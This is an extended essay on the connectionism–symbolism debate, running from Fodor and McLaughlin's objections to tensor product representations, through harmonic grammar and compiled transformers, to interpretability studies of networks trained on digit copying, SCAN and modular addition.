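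Having Jack as its subject is therefore a property of the whole pattern. The activity of other units can depend on this property even though no separate part of the pattern represents Jack, just as the reading on a kitchen scale depends on the total weight of a bowl of fruit even though no single piece has that weight. So Fodor and McLaughlin are wrong to infer that something is not a cause because it is not separately present. Whether anything in a particular network responds to the subject depends on that network's weights.

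### Passives without unpacking

David Chalmers tried to settle the matter by experiment. He granted that a network would essentially be implementing symbol processing if it always had to unpack a pattern into its parts before using it. In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990), he therefore trained a network to turn encoded active sentences into passive ones without first decoding them. *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993) discusses the result at more length.

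Chalmers encoded the sentences with a recursive auto-associative memory, a type of network devised by Jordan Pollack. It had three groups of 13 input units, a hidden layer of 13 units and three groups of 13 output units. Each word had its own input code, with one unit switched on. He trained the network to reproduce its three inputs at the output, which forced the 13 hidden activations to carry information about all three words. These 13 numbers served as the code for the sentence.

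The network encoded longer sentences in more than one step. For "Michael is loved by John", it first encoded "is loved" and "by John" as 13 numbers each, then took "Michael" and those two codes as inputs. An empty symbol filled any unused input place. The output half of the network decoded a sentence from its 13 numbers, then did the same for any part that was itself a phrase.

The subject, verb and object each had five possible fillers, which gave 125 active sentences and 125 matching passives. The encoder learned to encode and decode all 250. Chalmers then trained a second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive. He used 75 randomly chosen pairs for training and kept the other 50 for testing.

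All 50 test outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence. A network trained in the opposite direction, from passive to active, also scored 100%. Chalmers pointed out that a network that had only memorised 75 associations would have done no better than chance on the new sentences. He concluded that the network was sensitive to the structure of sentences whose parts were not explicitly present in the activation patterns, and described the operation as "direct and holistic".

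The scores support the first conclusion better than the second. The second network had its own hidden layer, whose 13 units might have separated the words and recombined them in a new order. Chalmers had not built in a decoding step, but training could have produced an equivalent, and correct outputs can't show whether it did. Reversing the signs of two units is a clearer case of a direct operation because all the arithmetic is visible, though a person chose that operation and the network did not learn it.

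The test was also easier than it may appear. The encoder had already seen the 50 test sentences. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that Chalmers's encoder generalised only to a limited extent when he trained it on a sample of the sentences. The paper attributes this to the codes he chose for the words and reaches 100% with different ones. Each name would also have been the subject of about 15 of the 75 active training sentences and the object of about 15. The second network was therefore tested on new combinations of words, but almost certainly never on a familiar name in an unfamiliar position. Someone who learns a new name from "Zoe loves Mary" can immediately understand "Mary loves Zoe", and the experiment didn't test for this ability.

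Chalmers wanted only to show that such a network could exist. He did not offer it as a model of how people learn, since people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences before they can form a passive. Brian McLaughlin objected that forming real passives involves more than the network did, such as changing the form of the verb. Hadley replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn's own examples of systematicity involved only reordering and separating parts.

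Lormand had predicted that networks would have to unpack their patterns. He was answering the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who argued that a representation can have parts without being a string of them, as long as some reliable process can build it from the parts and recover the parts from it. Lormand compared such representations to abbreviations, which save storage space but must be expanded before anyone can reason with them. Someone planning breakfast around a cup of coffee with white sugar, for example, has to be able to think about the cup separately from its contents.

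The sign-reversal example refutes Lormand's general claim, because exchanging subject and object uses the structure of the pattern without expanding it. But a network needs different weights for each such operation, and planning breakfast could draw on almost anything a person knows, so Lormand may still be right about such open-ended reasoning.

### Many ways to divide a vector

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a vector, unlike a sentence, has no unique set of parts. The pattern [[2, 0], [0, 2]] can be divided into Jack as subject plus Jill as object, or into (2, 0) in the role (1, 0) plus (0, 2) in the role (0, 1). The four activations give no reason to prefer one division over the other.

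Guarini answered that sentences can also be divided in different ways. "Jack loves Jill" could be cut into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A symbolic program doesn't cut it this way because its designers built it to treat spaces as boundaries, and designers can likewise build a network to use particular roles. Smolensky's theorem strengthens this reply, because once the designer has chosen independent roles, only one set of fillers fits a given pattern.

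This is a good defence of a network that someone has designed. In a trained network, nobody has chosen the roles, so an analyst has to discover them. Roles that fit are dangerously easy to find, because every possible pattern on the four units is a sum of two fillers in the subject and object roles above, including patterns that have nothing to do with Jack, Jill or love. The analyst would also have to find the same few fillers recurring in different sentences, and show that later parts of the network use those roles to process the pattern. The objection to tensor products fails, but it remains a serious warning about evidence from trained networks.

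### Permitting and requiring

The last of the three objections concerned systematicity. Fodor and McLaughlin accepted that Smolensky might wire up a network that can represent "Jack loves Jill" if and only if it can represent "Jill loves Jack". But they argued that he could equally wire up one that pairs "Jack loves Jill" with an unrelated thought, or with *The Last of the Mohicans*. They regarded the systematicity of minds as a law of nature, and they wanted a theory under which minds must be systematic.

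Guarini thought the objection should address the tensor product architecture rather than connectionist architecture in general. Connectionist designs vary so much that being connectionist guarantees almost nothing, but the tensor product architecture is much more specific. Given vectors for Jack, Jill and the two roles, the same multiplication and addition produce all four sentences about who loves whom, so a designer would have to add something to prevent one of them.

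Chalmers noted that a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody takes this to show that human systematicity is an accident. He thought a full explanation would identify a property that makes networks systematic and show why normal development produces networks with that property. He acknowledged that connectionists had supplied only the first part.

Smolensky made the same complaint about classical theory, writing in a passage that Hadley quotes that it "gets systematicity by assuming it" and does not derive it from anything more basic. Hadley considered this unfair, because it is easy to imagine an algorithm that would recombine symbols in different orders. But he also concluded, in Smolensky's favor, that classical symbols produce systematic thought only when suitable algorithms operate on them, that weights have the same role in a network, and that natural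 selection could have produced either the algorithms or the weights.

Lormand's discussion of evolution supports the same conclusion. An insect with only four thoughts, about warm or cold food and warm or cold water, could be born with a separate unit for each. People have far too many thoughts for that, and their thoughts differ from person to person, so evolution must have supplied some general mechanism. Lormand presented this as a defence of Fodor and Pylyshyn, who believed the mechanism had to be classical, but a network that binds any filler to any role is also general enough.

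The supposed law of systematicity may also be less strict than the objection requires. Hadley cited evidence that children are not strongly systematic when they first learn to speak. Others thought adults also depart from perfect systematicity in ways the simple classical explanation doesn't account for.

So the objection favours neither side. Both can describe mechanisms that would make a mind systematic, but in the 1990s neither could show why human brains must contain such a mechanism. The argument continued, and Niklasson and van Gelder (1994) wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* that they knew of no major supporter of the classical view who had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity.

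### Split-level architecture

A tensor product network might also differ from a classical one by having what Guarini, following Smolensky, calls a split-level architecture, in which meanings belong to patterns of activation but exact laws hold only for units. In a classical architecture, meanings and exact laws are found at the same level.

Fodor and McLaughlin saw nothing special in this, because scientists can always gain precision by moving to a lower level, from units to molecules and from molecules to quarks, without discrediting the level above. Guarini replied that faulty hardware does not explain the lost precision. If both kinds of architecture ran on neurons that never misfired, an account in terms of symbols would predict everything the classical system does, but an account in terms of patterns would still fail to predict some of what the split-level system does.

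This reply works only for some networks, and Guarini limits the claim to non-linear ones. The four-unit example shows why this limit is necessary. For every possible state, reversing the signs in the right column and then reading off the subject and object gives the same result as reading them off first and then exchanging them. This meets the previous section's test for implementation, so the network implements the rule "exchange subject and object" in the strict sense, even though neither name is physically present in it.

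Now suppose each unit also replaces negative numbers with zero. "Jack loves Jill" contains no negative numbers and stays the same. "Jill loves Jack" changes from [[2, 0], [0, −2]] to [[2, 0], [0, 0]], and the subject and the object both come out as (1, 0), an equal blend of Jack and Jill. An account in terms of names and roles can't explain why only the second sentence changes, because the difference depends on the values of the individual units.

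Guarini had two reasons for denying that tensor product networks implement a classical architecture: the parts of their activation patterns are not physically present, and the networks' exact laws hold only for units. He thought the first reason was enough even if the second failed. But his definition of implementation is essentially Smolensky's, and the linear network meets it for the exchange it performs, so only the second reason counts under that definition.

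### Whether the parts need to be side by side

In *Language of Thought* (1997), the philosopher Murat Aydede argued that both sides had misunderstood the classical view. He started from the language of thought hypothesis, according to which people think in an inner system of representations that resembles a language. He took two conditions from Fodor and Pylyshyn's own definition. A complex representation must be built from simpler ones, and its meaning must depend on their meanings and how they are combined. Mental processes must also be causally sensitive to this structure. Neither condition requires the parts to sit side by side, as words do on a page.

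Van Gelder had claimed that networks with non-concatenated parts (parts that are not strung together) are incompatible with the language of thought. Yet in a passage that Aydede quotes, he also called concatenation and non-concatenation "two very different ways of implementing compositional structure". Aydede accepted that description and argued that if the two sides differ only over implementation, they don't disagree about the language of thought, which is a hypothesis about the cognitive level. The same reasoning counts against Fodor and McLaughlin, who had made physical presence part of their definition of a classical constituent.

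The example of 7 and 3 supports Aydede. A program that stored every pair of numbers as a sum and a difference would still be a program about pairs, and its users might never notice how the pairs were stored. The argument from systematicity requires only that a mind able to combine the parts in one way can combine them in another, so it also gives no reason to care how the parts are joined.

Aydede argued that a network meeting both conditions would be a language of thought of a new and possibly exciting kind, though he did not claim that any existing network met them. Guarini had concluded instead that the success of tensor products would show the language of thought hypothesis to be false. He took the hypothesis to require that the parts be physically present, so the disagreement is largely about how to define "language of thought". Aydede's definition fits the arguments for the hypothesis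 better, but under it the hypothesis implies less about what is physically in the head.

Aydede's definition also leaves Smolensky more room than it first seems to. It requires processes to be sensitive to structure, but it doesn't require laws about that structure to hold without exception. The network that blends Jack and Jill whenever an activation falls below zero might handle most of its sentences correctly because of their structure. It could then have a language of thought in this sense, even if the rules of that language described the network only approximately.

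## 1992–2024: Networks designed to compute symbolic functions

The network that exchanges Jack and Jill by reversing two signs follows its symbolic rule without exception because its designer chose the patterns and weights to fit the rule. From the early 1990s, Smolensky and his collaborators worked out how much more of the semantic level a designer could make exact, beginning with grammar.

### Grammar as a score

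Linguists often write a grammar as a set of rules for building sentences step by step. Géraldine Legendre, Yoshiro Miyata and Smolensky developed an alternative called harmonic grammar, which gives every possible structure a numerical score called harmony. The structures with the highest harmony are the grammatical ones. The room network maximised the same quantity when it filled in a kitchen.

Each rule in a harmonic grammar adds a positive or negative number to a structure's harmony score when two particular constituents occupy two particular positions. Rules are limited to pairs of constituents because each connection in the network joins two units. If a tensor product encodes the structure, the sum of these numbers equals the harmony calculated from the network's weights and activations, so harmony has an exact value at both levels.

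It isn't obvious that rules about pairs are enough. A toy grammar of English might allow a sentence to be "the dog" followed by "barks", or "the dogs" followed by "bark". It might also allow a subjunctive clause, as in "I insist that the dog bark", to be "the dog" followed by "bark". The faulty sentence "the dog bark" would then pass a check of two items at a time, because a sentence can begin with "the dog", a sentence can end with "bark", and "the dog" can come before "bark".

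In *Harmonic Grammars for Formal Languages* (1992), Smolensky solved this problem by splitting each category into subtypes that have only one permitted expansion. "Sentence" splits into "singular sentence" and "plural sentence". Each item receives a penalty equal to the number of links it should have in a complete tree. The penalty is 1 for a word, 2 for a general category such as "sentence", and 3 for a subtype. Every permitted link between an item and the one above it adds 2 to the score, and a permitted category at the top of the tree adds 1.

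| Analysis (counting "the dog" as one word) | Penalties | Top of tree | Permitted links | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog barks" as a singular sentence | −7 | +1 | +6 | 0 |
| "The dog bark" as a singular sentence | −7 | +1 | +4 | −2 |
| "The dog bark" as a plural sentence | −7 | +1 | +4 | −2 |
| "The dog bark" as a subjunctive clause | −7 | +1 | +6 | 0 |

In a legal tree the links exactly cancel the penalties, and any missing link leaves the total below zero. Smolensky proved that such a harmonic grammar exists for every context-free language, one whose rules expand a category the same way whatever surrounds it. He then extended the construction to unrestricted grammars, which can generate any set of strings that a computer program could list.

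These results concern which structures are grammatical, not how a network could find them. For some unrestricted grammars, no procedure can decide for every string whether it belongs to the language, so even if a score picks out the right structures, there isn't always a procedure for finding them.

### When one constraint outranks another

Harmonic grammar led to Optimality Theory, which Prince and Smolensky developed in the early 1990s. According to this theory, all languages share the same constraints and differ only in how they rank them. Smolensky's example is the English sentence "it rains", which in Italian is just "piove" ("rains"). One constraint requires every sentence to have a subject, and another requires every word to contribute to the meaning. English ranks the first constraint higher, so the sentence needs "it" even though the word adds no meaning. Italian ranks the second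 higher, so it leaves the subject out. Even in English, "it rains it" is wrong, because the extra "it" violates the second constraint again without helping to satisfy the first.

The ranking is strict, so a single violation of the higher constraint is worse than any number of violations of the lower one. A harmonic grammar adds penalties, so enough small penalties would normally outweigh a large one. Suppose each meaningless word carries a penalty of 1, a missing subject carries a penalty of w, and some subjects in the language need three meaningless words.

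| Sentence | Missing subject | Meaningless words | Harmony if w = 2 | Harmony if w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subject | 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Subject of one meaningless word | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Subject of three meaningless words | 0 | 3 | −3 | −3 |

When w is 2, the grammar includes a subject if doing so requires one meaningless word but omits it if doing so requires three. When w is 4, the grammar includes the subject in both cases. If no sentence can contain more than three meaningless words, a weight of 4 always gives the same result as the strict ranking.

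The same method works for longer rankings. If sentences can violate each constraint at most three times, the weights can be 1, 4, 16 and so on. Violations of the two lowest constraints then add up to at most 3 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 15, which is less than the 16 for one violation of the third. Smolensky had argued in 1988 that symbolic laws become exact only in a limit, such as infinitely strong connections. Here finite weights are enough, but they grow quickly, and a tenth constraint would need a weight of 262,144. If there were no maximum number of violations, no fixed set of weights would guarantee the ranking.

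### A symbolic function without symbolic steps

In *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (2012), Smolensky combined these results with the tensor product and described one system in three ways. The symbolic description contains trees, such as [Jack [loves Jill]], and functions that turn one tree into another. In the vectorial description, each tree is a vector and each function is an operation on vectors. The neural description adds a choice of coordinates, which turns each vector into a list of activations and each operation into a table of weights.

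One theorem covers functions built from a few basic operations on trees: taking the left branch, taking the right branch, joining two trees, and replacing some symbols with others. With a suitable tensor product, each operation is a linear transformation, so every output is a weighted sum of inputs. A series of linear transformations is also linear, so a network can compute any of these functions in one step, with one table of weights.

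In Smolensky's example, a network turns the sentence "Few world leaders are admired by George Bush" into the logical form admire(George Bush, few world leaders). The rearrangement takes nine basic operations, seven extractions and two joins. A symbolic program would take the right branch of the sentence, then the left branch of the result, and so on, with a smaller tree in its memory after each extraction. The network multiplies the activations by the weights once, so it has no states between the input and the output where an analyst could find the intermediate trees.

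Smolensky's position depends on this difference between a function and a process. The function is exactly symbolic, in that the network produces the right output tree for every input tree, but no algorithm over symbols describes how it does so. He concluded that if human cognition works this way, the symbol-manipulating algorithms that traditional artificial intelligence looked for do not exist, although symbolic descriptions of what the mind computes can still be correct. In 1988, he had instead stressed that symbolic laws were only approximately true.

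The network passes the test for implementation, so a defender of the classical view could reasonably call it a classical machine with unusually powerful basic operations. But on this reading, the symbolic account describes only which function the network computes, and explaining how it produces the output requires looking at the weights. A program should also take longer as the number of extractions grows, while the network always takes one step.

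The theorem shows that such networks are possible, not that minds or trained networks work this way. It also covers only a narrow class of functions. A linear transformation handles each symbol's contribution separately, so it can't treat passive sentences one way and active sentences another. And although a finite description specifies the weights for trees of every size, a real network has room only for trees up to some depth. If each branching uses two role units, positions ten levels down require 1,024 role units for every unit in a filler.

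### Why the network has to round off

Networks that maximise harmony have a further problem, because the highest harmony usually lies between the patterns that stand for symbols. Take a single unit whose activation a is 1 if a sentence has a subject and 0 if it has none, and let its harmony be

H = 0.6a − 0.5a²

Harmony is 0 without a subject and 0.1 with one, so the grammar favours including the subject. But Harmony reaches its maximum, 0.18, when the subject's activation is 0.6, which matches no possible sentence because a subject is either present or absent. Conflicting constraints generally produce intermediate activations like this.

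Smolensky therefore added a second process, quantization, which pushes the network towards patterns that have a discrete reading. Tupper, Smolensky and Cho (2018), in *Discrete symbolic optimization and Boltzmann sampling by continuous neural dynamics*, expressed quantization as a penalty Q, which is zero at every discrete pattern and negative everywhere else. The network maximises H + qQ, where q grows during processing. For the single unit, Q could be −a²(1 − a)². The maximum then moves from 0.6 to about 0.79 when q is 1, to 0.98 when q is 10 and to 0.998 when q is 100, but it does not reach 1 for any finite q.

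The timing matters because a large q also creates a second, lower peak near zero. Suppose the unit starts at 0 and climbs towards 0.6. If q jumps to 10 when the activation has only reached 0.2, the unit falls back to about 0.03, and the network produces the sentence without its subject. If q jumps after the activation has reached 0.6, the unit ends at 0.98. Raising q too quickly therefore still produces a result with a clear symbolic interpretation, but it may be the wrong one.

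With many units, the network also needs randomness to escape from lower peaks, as the circuit network did. In 2012 Smolensky had only simulations as evidence that the whole process worked. Tupper and colleagues later proved that some schedule for changing q and the amount of randomness brings the network arbitrarily close to the best discrete structure, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

In several of Smolensky's simulations of language processing, the probability of an output was roughly proportional to e^(H/T), where H is the output's harmony and T is the temperature, or amount of randomness. If T is 1, an output whose harmony is 2 below the best is about 0.14 times as likely as the best one, and an output 4 below is about 0.02 times as likely. Harmony falls when the output departs from what the speaker intended and when it breaks the grammar. Errors therefore tend to resemble the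 correct answer and to be grammatical, which Smolensky considered key properties of human mistakes.

The grammar describes the network exactly only in a limit, just as the laws of circuits did in 1988. Unlike those laws, the grammar is defined by scores that also predict, approximately, how the network will depart from it. The analyst can state that prediction in symbols, without listing the activations.

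### A program compiled into a transformer

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, went further and designed a network whose individual steps are symbolic. They wanted to know how a transformer could do in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from an example in the prompt without any change to its weights. In one task, the prompt shows that "B C V D E" becomes "D E V B C", and the network has to turn "F G V J K L" into "J K L V F G".

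They first wrote a program for the task as a list of productions, or condition–action rules. Each position in the text has several variables, such as its symbol and its field, which is the slot it occupies in the pattern. When two positions hold the same symbol, one production copies the field label from the earlier position to the later one. Once D and E have the label "field 2" in the first half of the example, D and E in the second half receive it too. Other productions use these labels to work out the new order and then write the answer one symbol at a time.

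A pair of compilers then translates the program into weights, with one layer for each of its 29 productions. Every variable has its own block of units, one for each possible value, and the unit for the current value is on. Attention checks the condition by finding the first position whose variables match exactly. The layer carries out the action by adding twice the new value to the old one and resetting the block so that only the largest activation remains. For example, if a block has three possible fields and the label changes from field 1 to field 2, the calculation is

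(1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (1, 2, 0) → (0, 1, 0)

The reset does at once, in every layer, what quantization does gradually, so errors never build up.

The compiled network answered correctly on all 1,000 prompts in each of four test sets. A small transformer that Smolensky and colleagues trained on about 280,000 prompts scored 99.97% on new prompts of the kind it was trained on. Its score fell to 69% when every slot held seven symbols, more than in training, and to 22% when the pattern had seven slots. It scored below 1% with symbols that had appeared in its training only in simple copying exercises. This contrast is unsurprising, and the perfect scores mainly confirm that the compilers work, because the designers wrote the general rule into the compiled network while the transformer had to learn it.

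This is implementation in the strict sense. If an analyst reads each block by which unit is on, the network passes the test in every state it can reach, and at every layer as well as at the end. The 2012 network for passives computed a symbolic function but had no symbolic steps, while this one has both. The program therefore gives a complete, formal and precise account of the network, which Smolensky had denied was generally possible for intuition. The result also extends beyond rearranging strings, since he and his colleagues proved that their programming language can express any computable function.

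The compiled network doesn't refute Smolensky's 1988 hypotheses, because they were about distributed patterns and the network has one unit for each value of each variable. Smolensky and colleagues state that their analysis also covers distributed versions. In a distributed version, the reset would have to compare the strengths of whole patterns instead of the activations of single units. An ordinary non-linear function would mix the patterns together, as in the two-unit network of 1986.

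The network also differs from an ordinary transformer, which has no such reset and spreads its attention over many positions. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows the consequence for transformers produced by another compiler, ALTA. They compute a symbolic program exactly only in the limit, as a number that multiplies the attention scores goes to infinity. If the scores of two positions differ by 1, for example, multiplying them by 1 gives the better match 73% of the attention, and multiplying them by 10 gives it 99.995%. Without some form of rounding, a compiled transformer with ordinary attention is therefore a case of refinement, though the designer can make the approximation as close as desired.

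Smolensky and colleagues said that they had studied what transformers can compute, not what they learn. Their program provides precise hypotheses about trained models, such as which positions a model should attend to at a given stage. They wrote that finding the mechanisms in trained models would vindicate symbolic theory. But trained transformers perform the task with far fewer than 29 layers, so they can't be carrying out one production per layer in the same way.

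### Compilers since 2024

RASP (2021) is a language for describing what transformers compute, and Tracr (2023) compiles RASP programs into transformers. In January 2026, the survey *The New Compiler Stack* still listed program size and the variety of operations as serious limits. By the end of the year, compilers had put a working processor and a file system into the weights of Qwen3.5, an open language model. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes these projects and extends one of them to place a second trained network inside the first. The inner network has to meet numerical limits so that the host can reproduce its calculations exactly. This exactness depends on how the host stores numbers, which a purely symbolic description leaves out.

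Language models can now write such weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), models received the rules and source code of a game and produced the weights of a network that plays it. Judging by their notes, they first devised a rule-based strategy and then assigned a computation to each hidden unit. One of the networks used only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Many of those weights were in the hundreds, which made the units behave like on/off switches. Smolensky had described this limit of strong connections in 1988. The ordinary programs that the models wrote still played better than their networks.

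Training won't necessarily find a network that someone can write. *Spec2Weights* (2026) cites work by Lehmann (2026), who had language models turn the rules of games into small networks. Lehmann then trained networks of the same design from scratch, and they did far worse.

*Weights to Code* (2026) works in the opposite direction and recovers programs from trained weights. Its method relies on a transformer designed to keep different functions in separate parts, so the network is readable partly by design. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of looking for tensor products in ordinary networks that nobody had designed to contain them.

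## 2019–2026: Higher-level algorithms found in small trained networks

Researchers first looked for hidden tensor products in networks that did little more than copy digits. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and update the same hidden activations at each step. An encoder read up to six digits and ended with 60 activations, and a decoder had to reproduce the digits from those activations alone. Smolensky was one of the researchers, but nothing in the networks' design favoured roles and fillers.

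### Replacing an encoding with a tensor product

McCoy and colleagues first guessed a set of roles, such as "first digit" and "second digit". They then searched for digit vectors and role vectors whose tensor products, summed and linearly transformed, came closest to the encoder's activations. Finally, they gave the decoder these approximations in place of the encoder's activations and counted how often it still produced the right sequence. They did not retrain the decoder, so a bad guess about the roles would give it vectors it could not decode.

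The intact copying network was right 99.9% of the time. The table shows the decoder's accuracy with fitted encodings on copying and three other tasks.

| Task | Position from the left | Position from the right | Position from both ends | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the digits | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reverse them | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Take digits alternately from each end | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
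| Sort them | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

The "both ends" column looks better than it should, because that scheme has 21 role vectors where the one-sided schemes have six, and includes both as special cases. The other columns are more informative, and show that the copying network mostly encodes position counting from the left and the reversing network from the right. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and the sorting network seems to have discarded it.

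These failures matter for the old objection that a vector can be divided into parts in any number of ways. Many divisions are possible in principle, but the decoder can't use most of the ones in the table. The method didn't work for a network that read the digits in both directions. None of the six role schemes the researchers tried fitted it, though the network was also worse at its task, with an accuracy of 83%.

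McCoy and colleagues then studied four published networks that encode English sentences, which other researchers had trained on tasks such as rating film reviews. A tensor product that recorded the words without their positions did nearly as well as any other. For one of the networks, SPINN, classifiers on three tasks gave the same output for the fitted encoding as for the original 74% of the time without positions and 73% to 76% with them. Structure helped more when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with agreement for SPINN rising from 58% to 76% when the roles were positions in a parse tree.

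The researchers suspected that these encodings combine a list of words with partial information about structure, though they couldn't rule out a role scheme they hadn't tried. They concluded that recurrent networks learn structured representations only when the task requires them. If so, we can't tell from a network's architecture alone whether a symbolic description fits it.

### Letting a network find the roles

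Guessing the roles works for digits but not for tasks with less obvious structure. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues therefore built a second network to learn the roles (*Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, 2019). They tested it on SCAN, a task of translating commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left" becomes "turn left, turn left, jump".

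A recurrent network with 100 hidden units produced the right actions for 98.5% of the test commands. Soulos and colleagues replaced its encodings with tensor products built from different role schemes. Learned roles gave the right actions for 94.8% of commands. The best hand-designed scheme, which identifies each word by its neighbours, reached 44%, and the other hand-designed schemes all stayed below 11%.

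The role-learning network could assign a word a blend of several of its 50 roles. When the researchers replaced each blend with its strongest role, accuracy fell to about 82%, but it recovered to 92.4% after they refitted the vectors to single roles. The encoding is therefore close to discrete, although nobody had required it to be.

The roles were only numbered, so Soulos and colleagues had to work out what they meant. Role 30 goes only to the word "and". Role 17 appears only in commands that contain "after". The last word before "after" gets role 8, and the last word of the command that follows gets role 46, which is useful because words like "twice" and "thrice" come last. Their full set of rules predicted every role in 98.7% of sequences. With these rules and the fitted vectors, one can closely approximate the network's encoding of nearly any command without running the encoder.

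They also edited the encodings. They took the activations for "jump opposite left", subtracted the binding for "opposite" and added the one for "around", and the decoder produced the actions for "jump around left". It usually still gave the right actions after several such edits in a row. This is the experiment that the four-unit example of Jack and Jill allowed only on paper, and it shows that parts with no units of their own can control what a trained network does. (Researchers later turned such interventions into a formal test.)

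The tensor product describes the network's state at only one point, between the encoder and the decoder. Soulos and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know how the weights turn a string of words into a tensor product. Such an encoding also doesn't guarantee that a network will handle unfamiliar combinations. Griffiths and colleagues cite several studies in which networks trained on perfectly systematic data failed to generalise systematically.

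### Adding numbers by turning circles

Researchers needed networks small enough that they could follow a calculation from beginning to end. They came to favour networks that do modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-block transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 positions. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the others right. They then worked out from its weights and activations how it adds the numbers.

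The method is easiest to follow on the 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. The network has no protractor, so it stores each angle as a cosine and a sine: (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. Its attention and hidden units then combine these numbers according to two identities from school trigonometry:

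cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The pair (0.87, 0.5) is the point at 30°. In the last step, the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

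One circle isn't enough for 113 numbers, because some wrong answers lie very close to the right one. The network uses five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On one of them, consecutive numbers are 14 places apart, so an answer that is off by 8 lands 112 places from the right one, which is one place short of a full turn. It scores 0.998 on that circle, where the right answer scores 1. But if all five circles count equally, its total is only 1.4, while the right answer's is 5.

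### What the rotations leave over

A formula with one cosine wave for each of the five circles reproduces 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested this explanation by replacing parts of the network with the formula's predictions and measuring the loss, which is lower when the network assigns higher probability to the right answers.

| Change to the network | Loss |
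|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with fitted waves | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden units' activations that carry the five circles | 0.00000012 |
| Replace the output scores with the five-wave formula | 0.00000005 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Without its circles, the network does worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of about 4.7. Keeping only the circles improves its performance.

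The lower loss shows that the formula adds better than the network, but it doesn't prove that the formula describes what the network is actually doing. The 5% that the formula leaves out is also part of the network's behavior. Someone can ignore this remainder when predicting which answer the network gives, but not when predicting exactly how confident it will be. This is close to what Smolensky called refinement, except that here the researchers measured the error afterward instead of deriving it from the weights. The other 79 hidden units also fit a single wave less well.

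The same network shows how a rule can be partly present, as Rumelhart and McClelland had suggested in 1986. It first memorised its training examples, in about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, its performance on new sums hardly changed, but the circles were forming. The researchers could tell because deleting the circles increasingly damaged its performance on the memorised sums. The network suddenly began to get new sums right only when it shed its memorised answers, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, so its answers alone would have suggested that it learned the rule all at once.

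### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add on a clock with 59 positions and found that some got every sum right with a different procedure from the rotating one. They called the rotating procedure "the clock" and the new one "the pizza".

A pizza network also places numbers on circles, but it takes the point halfway between them instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15°, half the angle of the answer. The midpoint for 12 and 1 lies in the same direction. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains the midpoint.

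Unlike the clock, this method has trouble with numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. On a 12-hour dial of radius 1, the midpoint of 12 and 1 is 0.97 from the centre, but that of 10 and 3 is only 0.26. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both exactly at the centre, so they can't be used to tell the two sums apart. With an odd number of positions, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that sums that are hard to distinguish on one can be distinguished on another. When Zhong and colleagues left such a network with only its main circle, it got 33% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91%.

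The two procedures therefore predict different scores:

clock: cos(a + b − c)

pizza: |cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c)

Here a, b and c are the angles of the two numbers and the candidate answer, and the extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When the researchers isolated single circles in a pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores. The clock formula explained about 75%, which might have seemed a good fit if there had been no other formula to compare it with.

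Which procedure a network learns depends partly on its architecture. The clock has to multiply activations, which attention makes easier, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary hidden units compute easily. As Zhong and colleagues reduced attention, networks switched from the clock to the pizza, and wider networks switched after a smaller reduction.

Many networks fitted neither description. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that had learned the task arranged their numbers in circles, as did about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest used lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study. The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found was real, but it poorly predicted how other networks would do the task.

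### Looking for one description

Several researchers have looked for a description that covers all these networks. An early attempt, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), extended the rotation method to other operations, including combining permutations (reorderings of a list). Other researchers analyzed networks trained on permutations and found a different mechanism.

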